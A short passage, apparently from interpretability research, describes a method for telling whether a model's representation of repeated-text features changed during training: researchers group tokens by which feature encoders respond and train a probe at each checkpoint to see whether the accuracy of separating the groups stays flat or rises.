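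These tests compare two groups of tokens, which researchers can define without naming them. For the repeated-text features, they could take the tokens that activate the latest of the three and divide them by whether the earliest one's encoder also responds. They could then train a probe at each checkpoint to separate the two groups. If the probe is equally accurate at every checkpoint, the model probably represented the distinction all along. If its accuracy rises when one feature replaces another, the model's own representation probably changed at about that time.
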